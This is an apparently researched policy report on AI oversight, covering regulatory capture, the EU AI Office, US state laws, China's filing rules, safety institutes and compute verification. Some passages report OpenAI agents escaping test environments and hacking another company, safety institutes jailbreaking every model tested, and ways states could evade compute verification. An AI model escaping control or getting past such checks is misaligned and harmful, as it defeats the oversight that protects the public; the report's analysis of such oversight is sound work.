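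Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* notes that the commission called the rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", although four of its ten members dissented from the report. How the agencies were paid was only one cause. Many institutions were legally required to hold highly rated assets, which created demand for generous ratings. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* adds that the law barred the SEC from overseeing the agencies' methods. However, a study cited by Duflo and colleagues compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, as one would expect if payment mattered.

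In May 2010 the US Senate approved something like Gujarat's random draw. Under an amendment by Senator Al Franken, a board would have assigned an agency to rate each new complex security. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, only told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Senate investigators later suggested that the SEC rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Ranking AI evaluators this way would be much harder. Enough bonds default each year to show which agencies were too generous, but waiting for enough AI catastrophes to compare evaluators would be unacceptable.

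### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out certification work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA would otherwise need many more engineers. But the manufacturer still pays them while they check its work.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) drew on about 600,000 pages of records and blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture.

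Boeing found in a simulator that one of its test pilots needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. Federal guidelines assume four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA, according to a summary by the House Transportation Committee (2020), and the rules did not require it to. The committee also documented several cases in which Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf failed to pass on safety concerns. One raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not report them to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler.

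Having inspectors on Boeing's payroll does not explain everything that went wrong. The government paid the FAA's managers, yet they overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). In a survey, FAA employees said they thought management cared more about helping the industry achieve its goals.

Democratic staff wrote the House report. A panel of experts appointed by the Transportation Department had been less critical that January, judging the system of delegation effective. Congress kept the system but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and a manufacturer can face penalties for interfering with their work.

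Employees of AI developers will probably do much of the testing under any design, for the same reason that Boeing's employees did. The licensed safety officers in Thomas's plan for an industry body would be in a similar position. Their direct access to the body's board could help, but they would also need protection from an employer that disliked what they reported.

### How AI companies influence policy

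A public salary did not keep the FAA's managers independent, so a public AI agency could also come to favour the companies it oversees. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts how this might happen. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The table shows the channels of influence that the experts mentioned most.

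| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
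| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage through sponsored content and relationships with journalists | 7 |

Agenda-setting can be subtle. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than anyone else in the room. Another expert noted that companies' voluntary policies can set the agenda for later regulation. California's SB 53, which copied the form of companies' safety frameworks, might be an example. Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest, and most of their interviewees did not think US AI policy had been captured in this sense.

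The study has clear limits. The researchers did not choose the experts at random and did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interview counts show which channels experts worry about, but not which ones change policy. In early 2024, the United States also had hardly any AI rules to capture.

Lobbying figures are a more objective measure, but they don't show what companies asked for or whether they got it. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, with industry employing 85% of them. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's reported spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, but that total covers all subjects, many of them unrelated to AI.

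Companies might also overwhelm regulators with technical material when an agency invites public comments, since large ones can afford to submit a lot. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this using 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than those from other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. The researchers found little sign that public comments alone let companies control what regulators know.

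This fits the interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. Companies probably have more influence in private meetings and early drafting, which don't appear in public comments. Tran and colleagues also did not measure whether agencies gave some groups' comments more weight than others'.

### Do large developers want rules that hurt smaller ones?

In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His charge resembles the oldest theory of capture, in which established firms support strict rules because their smaller competitors cannot afford to comply.

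Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would make no sense to harm them. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its main duties. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023, saying that licences and audits should not apply to models below a high capability threshold.

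The thresholds mostly support the companies. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that spent $300 million a year on AI would avoid California's heaviest duties, and neither Anthropic's plan nor the FRONTIER Act would cover it. Its larger competitors would bear costs that it would not.

The charge is more plausible for a company just above a threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual sales, but 0.1% for one with $20 billion. Exempt companies could suffer too, if hospitals and banks began buying only certified models. A rule that requires developers to be able to withdraw a model would favour companies that keep their models closed, whatever their size.

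Few of the experts interviewed in 2024 were worried about this. Most feared that the industry would secure weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors. One of the three thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. Another said companies were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not successfully commercialised their products, but the largest developers have since done so. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which suggests they are not seeking it as a barrier against competitors.

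Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, is also doubtful. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. He worries more that a central AI regulator would face pressure from professions and industries that AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities and media companies. An agency that could block a model for safety reasons might come under pressure to block it to protect jobs. This is a good reason to define the agency's powers narrowly, whether or not developers want to capture it.

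### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A developer cannot shop for a lenient evaluator | The evaluator may be careless, or hope for a job with the developer |
| Pooled funding | A developer cannot withhold the fee after a bad report | Developers may still choose the evaluator, or jointly press for a small budget |
| Levy on computing | Income does not depend on direct payments from developers | Some of the largest sellers of computing also build models |
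| Majority-independent board | Industry members cannot outvote the others | Independent members may rely on industry for information |
| Cooling-off period | Inspectors have less reason to please a future employer | Fewer experts may take the job |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees can report what inspectors were not shown | Someone has to notice the problem and be willing to report it |
| Published dissent | Managers cannot quietly overrule their experts | Managers can still overrule them, and some findings have to stay secret |

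None of these remedies would work well alone. Pooled funding, for example, would still let developers choose the most lenient evaluator unless someone else assigned one. FINRA's board has a public majority, but critics still accuse FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it. Even the compulsory scheme in the FRONTIER Act, one of the proposals for licensed private verifiers, would let developers choose their verifier.

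A cooling-off period involves the hardest trade-off. A bank examiner who cannot join one bank for a year can still work for hundreds of others, but an AI inspector who had examined all five or six frontier developers could not work for any of them, and few other employers pay as well. Some of the best candidates would refuse the job unless the agency paid them more or continued their salary during the ban. A more basic problem, Wei and colleagues report, is that government ethics offices often don't know the AI industry well enough to recognise a conflict of interest.

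Whistleblowers helped the House committee investigate the 737 MAX, and they may matter even more in AI, where companies hold much of the evidence. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer on another team who found a problem might have less protection.

Publishing dissent takes few resources and could have helped at the FAA. There is a precedent at the Food and Drug Administration, which approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021 against the advice of its own statistical reviewer, then published the reviewer's objections. Medicare later decided to pay for the drug only in clinical trials. An AI agency could publish similar disagreements after removing dangerous technical details. But evaluators can publish their dissent only if the developer has no veto, and Anthropic had a veto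 over METR's review of its risk report.

These measures do less to limit informal influence on the officials who write the rules. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* recommends borrowing from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, including binding rules for contacts between government and companies. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that disclosure alone would curb industry influence. The researchers recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, which would make officials less dependent on what companies tell them.

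## Can public regulators keep up and stay independent?

Officials would depend less on companies if governments had more expertise, but governments have to recruit the experts first. The European Union, China and three American states now have laws on advanced AI, so there is some evidence of how public regulators cope. Britain and the United States also have public institutes that test models but cannot regulate them.

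### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created its AI Office in January 2024. The office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other AI systems. Its powers over developers come in three steps, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*:

1. It can demand documents and information.
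2. If these are insufficient, or its scientific panel warns of a large-scale danger, it can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access to the source code and appoint outside experts.
3. It can order the developer to reduce a risk and, in an extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the limit would exceed €9 billion. If a developer offers to fix a serious risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding, which nobody can do with the promises in the White House accord.

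Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Six days before that, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect. It kept the August date but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

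The office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Forkast reports that more than 30 developers received them. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that these requests followed the summer's hacking incidents. The companies had volunteered some documents, but the office found them insufficient.

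In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission had not announced a fine by then. Campaigners and several researchers wrote to EU leaders asking the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, penalties.

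Those incidents exposed what may be the office's largest legal gap. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act generally exempts testing before release, and OpenAI's agents escaped during internal training and tests. The Commission could argue that breaking into another company is no longer a test, and that the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to guard against loss of control. But a court might take years to settle the question.

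The office also has few people for this work. It employs more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety and compliance units, which do most of the enforcement, together had 71 staff when the new powers began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200.

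The Commission expects to offer about 40 more contract posts in 2027 if the budget allows, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). These may not relieve the shortage, because the office's new duties could absorb almost all of them. When it proposed the omnibus, the Commission estimated that those duties would take 53 full-time staff, 38 of them additional (Council of the EU document).

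### California, New York and Illinois

According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three state laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None requires a developer to get state approval before releasing a model.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, an agency better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the law did not cover the OpenAI agents' hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A loss of control generally counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the agents had only broken into computers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls this a mistake.

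In September California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of a stricter bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November the state published its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight. However, a governor's order mainly binds state agencies, so new duties for companies would probably need legislation. Newsom also leaves office in January 2027, and his successor may have other priorities. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

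New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. A first violation, such as a late report, can bring a fine of up to $1 million. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and has already opened registration. The department is a sensible choice because it has long examined banks and insurers and charges them for the cost. The version of the act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, so the new office will not be able to stop a dangerous release.

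Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits don't begin until 2028, and Congress could override the requirement before anyone has carried one out.

### China's filing system

China regulates AI services before they reach the public, and it started earlier than any of these states. Since August 2023, companies offering people in China generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. A company that builds its product on a model already on file can usually register with a local office through a simpler process.

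The company first tests the model against an official standard that lists 31 risks. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything. Officials can run their own tests before they accept the filing. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

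A Chinese official can therefore keep a chatbot off the market, which no state regulator in the United States can do. But the first risk on the list is content that violates "core socialist values". The tests concentrate on a model's answers and would reveal much less about whether an agent could break into a company's network. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they would not have covered an escape during internal testing. The regulator has no political independence, because it shares its staff and leadership with a Communist Party body.

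### Institutes that test but do not regulate

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has no legal right to see a model. Companies give it access voluntarily, often before release, and the two sides agree on what it may test and publish.

By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models and found a way around the safeguards of every system it examined. But the safeguards were getting harder to bypass. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

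The United States set up an AI Safety Institute in the same month as Britain, with an initial budget of $10 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *EU AI Office*. The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI. He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

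CAISI kept the agreements and still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. In May 2026 it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. But Lutnick also told it to assess foreign models and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The result may well be right, but it was convenient for an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI.

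Both institutes' findings have led companies to change their products. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after the institutes' testers found a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of forbidden request. But neither institute's results alone are publicly known to have stopped a release. CAISI came closest with Fable 5 in June 2026, but the Commerce Department made that decision.

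### How long rules take

Dates make the pacing problem easier to judge. The last column shows how many main models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released between the proposal and the date in the third column.

| Rule | Proposed | In force | Time taken | Models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months | 2 |
| California's SB 53, from its expanded draft | July 2025 | January 2026 | 6 months | 7 |
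| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | At least 15 |
| EU AI Act, up to enforcement against model developers | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | At least 25 |

The seven models in California's count were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and three versions of Claude. Anthropic released one of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the day Newsom signed the law. The count starts on 9 July 2025, when Senator Scott Wiener announced the expanded draft in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. That makes California look faster than it was, because Wiener had introduced an earlier bill in February 2024, which Newsom later vetoed. Counting from then, California took almost two years.

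These counts make the problem look worse than it is, because a duty to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons applies to GPT-5.2 just as it does to GPT-5. The detailed parts of a law go out of date much faster than a general duty like this. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident proved too narrow within seven months of taking effect.

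Enforcement adds further delay. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under another law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. If a case against an AI developer took as long, the developer might replace the model several times before being fined. An order to restrict the model could come sooner, but the Commission has never used that power.

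### Ways to shorten the gap

A legislature can set a goal and let a more specialised body write the details, but this saves time only if that body is faster than the legislature. The EU did this for high-risk AI, asking European standards organisations to turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. The standards were late, which is one reason the omnibus postponed the rules.

A code of practice worked better for general-purpose models. Independent experts began drafting it in autumn 2024, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but Christoph notes that signatories can expect more trust and fewer questions from the Commission than other developers. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but Meta refused. A code is also easier to revise than a law. The code's weakness, according to the open letter to EU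 leaders, is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computation a developer used and how its models performed in tests.

Regulators can also issue interim rules and correct them later, though rules made quickly can often be removed quickly by the next officials in charge. China labelled its 2023 measures "interim". In the United States, an agency that shows good cause can put a rule into effect at once and take public comments afterwards. The Biden administration used an interim rule in January 2025 to control exports of AI chips and the weights of some advanced models. In May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would cancel it.

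ARI's plan would use an expiry date to make Congress revisit the law. Such a date has already ended a useful US programme that had inspected chemical plants since 2007 for the risk that terrorists might steal or release dangerous substances. Congress had to renew the programme by July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the inspections stopped. An AI law would be safer if the old rules continued until legislators had voted on new ones.

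### Who can remove the regulator

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the dismissal was lawful, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

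The decision overturned a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of certain agencies from being fired at will. It could affect roughly two dozen multi-member agencies, according to Schonfeld's *Supreme Court strengthens Trump's firing power at independent agencies* (2026). The court exempted the governors of the Federal Reserve, as the World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (2026) reports.

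Congress could still give an AI regulator's commissioners fixed terms, but those terms would probably not protect them from dismissal. If the commissioners found a model unsafe and its developer was close to the White House, the president could replace them with people who would reverse the decision. Commissioners who wanted to keep their jobs might therefore avoid the conflict. Any industry body under the SEC has the same weakness, because the president could change how the SEC supervises it by replacing the SEC's members.

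Supporters of the ruling consider it democratic because voters elect the president, who should be able to direct the officials who carry out the law. That argument has some force for AI, since blocking a major model is a decision of great economic and military importance. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the ruling left the president "with far greater power than ever before". The argument for presidential control is weakest on the technical question of whether a model passed its tests, because the answer should not depend on who is president.

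Congress can still protect the examiners' work. It could require the agency to publish their findings before the commissioners decide, and let courts overturn a decision that ignored them. It could also let states keep regulating AI, since no president can dismiss state regulators. A federal law that cancelled state rules would therefore remove a safeguard against political pressure, as well as the duties those rules impose.

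The EU AI Office is vulnerable in a different way because it is part of the Commission's digital department, which also promotes the European AI industry. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently, but the commissioners, who also deal with trade and industrial policy, are responsible for fining model developers. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times found in September 2026 that the Commission had not decided whether to step up regulation, partly because of the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow.

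No national leader can dismiss a commissioner, and the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. A developer can also challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Under these rules, European officials who act against a company have more protection than their American counterparts. The rules do little if the commissioners choose not to act, because campaigners usually cannot force the Commission to open a case.

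### Whether the state can hire fast enough

Sceptics conclude that governments cannot hire or act fast enough to regulate frontier AI. Much of their evidence comes from the EU AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, while technical staff at leading companies could earn more than $1 million. Applications took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Only EU citizens could apply, and there was informal pressure to balance nationalities. The 2027 posts are also open only to EU citizens, and the first contract lasts one year, which is unlikely to attract someone with a secure job at a developer.

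The office was short of money from the beginning. Euronews (2024) reported that when the Commission set up the office, it told national governments that it had not counted on additional funding in the EU's budget plan, which ran until 2027.

Britain recruited much more successfully in a similar labour market. By August 2025 its institute had about 250 employees, roughly 90 of them technical, and at least two people had moved there from the AI Office that year. It accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs and has advertised pay packages of up to about £145,000. It also started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

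The comparison is not entirely fair, because the institute's researchers can study models without preparing legal cases, which many of them would probably find less interesting. Still, it shows that governments can choose their pay and hiring rules, and a legislature could give a regulator most of the British advantages.

US drug regulation provides better evidence that money can make an agency faster. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to meet deadlines. The median time to approve a new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to Congress's auditors. But Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. That supports Khan's case for giving an AI regulator a limited extension.

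Paying 150 specialists $500,000 each would cost Congress $75 million a year. That is five times CAISI's operating budget, but less than 6% of what the securities industry pays for FINRA. Political support would be harder to find than the money, since each specialist would earn more than the president, who is paid $400,000. Even then, the government would offer about half of what Thomas considers the going rate for a good AI engineer, so it would have to rely on people who cared about the work or wanted a few years of public service.

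A regulator's procedures are harder to speed up than its hiring. A regulator that skips public comments may miss an obvious flaw in its rule, and one that denies a developer a hearing may lose in court. Legislators can set short deadlines for comments and hearings, but removing either would make the regulator less accountable.

The next Congress will have an early chance to act on pay and funding. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys cited in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Congress must pass spending bills every year, so it could expand CAISI without first settling the licensing debate. Trump would still have to sign the bill, and his administration would decide whom to hire.

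## Could an international body detect and punish violations?

The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a developer and fine it for breaking the rules. An international body would often have to check a government instead, and a government can hide a data centre, threaten employees who talk and turn inspectors away at the border. An agreement to limit AI therefore needs verification, which is a way for each country to check that the others are complying.

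Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break this task into four questions:

- Did each declared model come from the training run that its developer describes?
- Does the model comply with the agreement, for example by passing required tests?
- Does the declared work account for everything that the known data centres did?
- Are there any hidden data centres?

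A country that wanted to cheat would evade whichever check was weakest. Even perfect inspections of its known data centres would achieve little if it could train a model somewhere else.

### The arithmetic of a large training run

California's law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer uses Nvidia H100 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the chip's theoretical speed. Reaching the threshold would take about 290 days with 10,000 chips and about 29 days with 100,000.

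The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of chips. The power figures and descriptions draw on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements.

| Chips | Power | Time for 10^26 operations | What a satellite would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 79 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 8 years | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
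| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 290 days | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 29 days | A very large site that uses as much power as about 80,000 American homes |

A developer that keeps its site small cannot also finish quickly. Cooling equipment reveals the larger sites. Ten thousand chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on a building that size would be unusual. A program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

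Power records are less conclusive. An electricity company would notice a customer that drew 10 megawatts day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do the same.

Inspectors could also count chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. If those chips were as fast as H100s, 1% of them would be enough for the 290-day run. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

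New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the specialised memory. Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a data centre, or halt production if a country cheated. But China is building its own chip industry, so its factories would have to admit inspectors too.

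### Smaller, scattered and secret runs

Better algorithms make these methods less useful over time. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years. A thousand chips could do that in 36 days, at a site that looks much like a supermarket from above.

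A developer could also split the work among smaller sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each have the same total speed as one site with 10,000, but each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. The chips would have to exchange results over long distances, which usually slows training, but newer methods need less communication. Somewhere between 1,300 and 30,000 data centres worldwide are at least as large as one of these sites, so inspectors would struggle to visit them all.

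Post-training, the further training of a finished model, takes much less computation. At the speed above, 100 chips would need 29 days to perform 10^23 operations, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement allows for modifying an existing model. A country that started from an open-weight model would have no large training run for inspectors to find.

The discussion so far assumes that no government is hiding its data centres. If one were, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think it would be difficult to hide 100,000.

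Baker and colleagues avoid some of these problems by considering only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. This spares universities and small firms from inspection. But they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even if run on a small scale.

### What inspectors could check inside a data centre

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still need to know what its chips are doing. One method is to check a developer's training records by repeating part of the work:

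1. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and code.
2. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random.
3. They repeat that stretch of training on computers that both sides trust, and see whether it produces the next saved copy.
4. They add up all the declared work and compare it with the amount the data centre could have done, judging by its power use.

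The last step is only approximate. At the speed above, 100,000 chips perform about 10^26 operations a month. If the estimate from the power meters were wrong by 5%, the developer could hide about 5 × 10^24 operations, more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1.

A newer proposal is to monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the inspectors' device records timed "fingerprints" of all the data going in and out. These are short codes that change if the data changes but don't reveal the data. The developer would later have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. Someone would still have to check whether that work complied with the agreement.

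The chips could also keep records themselves, but then each country would have to trust the chipmaker. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. Beijing would probably be even more suspicious of an American chip designed to report on Chinese data centres.

| Method | Usable today? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracking chips | Mostly | Many existing chips have no known owner or location |
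| Visiting data centres | Yes | Takes many inspectors, who cannot watch all the time |
| Satellite images and power records | Yes, for large sites | Small sites look ordinary |
| Repeating part of a training run | Needs development | Developers might design code and data to fool the check |
| Logs kept by the chips | Needs development | The manufacturer or owner might tamper with them |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Needs development | The strongest versions require new hardware |
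| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Yes | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| National intelligence | Yes | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, conclude that countries could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence) and need little preparation. The other three rely on chips, sensors and devices that intercept data. A determined state could probably get around these three until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as feasible now, but it cites a study that describes the strictest audits, with surprise visits and constant monitoring for deception, as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

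Governments could test the verification methods an agreement might need before they sign one. The United States already needs to know where its exported chips end up, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls for these tests. Officials could, for example, inspect foreign data centres by video or audit how much computing capacity a cloud company supplies to each customer.

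Verification can only show that a country followed the rule as written. A government might prove that its model scored below the agreed limit on a biology test, even though the test did not measure what made the model dangerous.

### What nuclear inspectors missed and found

Most countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to build them and must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Its inspectors check the records, measure the material, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it between visits. They also study satellite images and test dust for traces of undeclared nuclear work.

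Iraq passed regular inspections in the 1980s while it secretly tried to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a complex that the inspectors were visiting. They checked the material Iraq had declared, but they had little power to look elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Since 1997, an additional protocol has given inspectors wider access, but only in countries that choose to accept it.

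The inspectors did much better in North Korea. In 1992 the government said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but IAEA samples showed it had done so several times. When the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the next month it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The IAEA could not punish North Korea's violations. As Baker and colleagues explain, the agency mainly reports violations to the UN Security Council and leaves enforcement to governments. The Council called on North Korea to comply in May 1993, but did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

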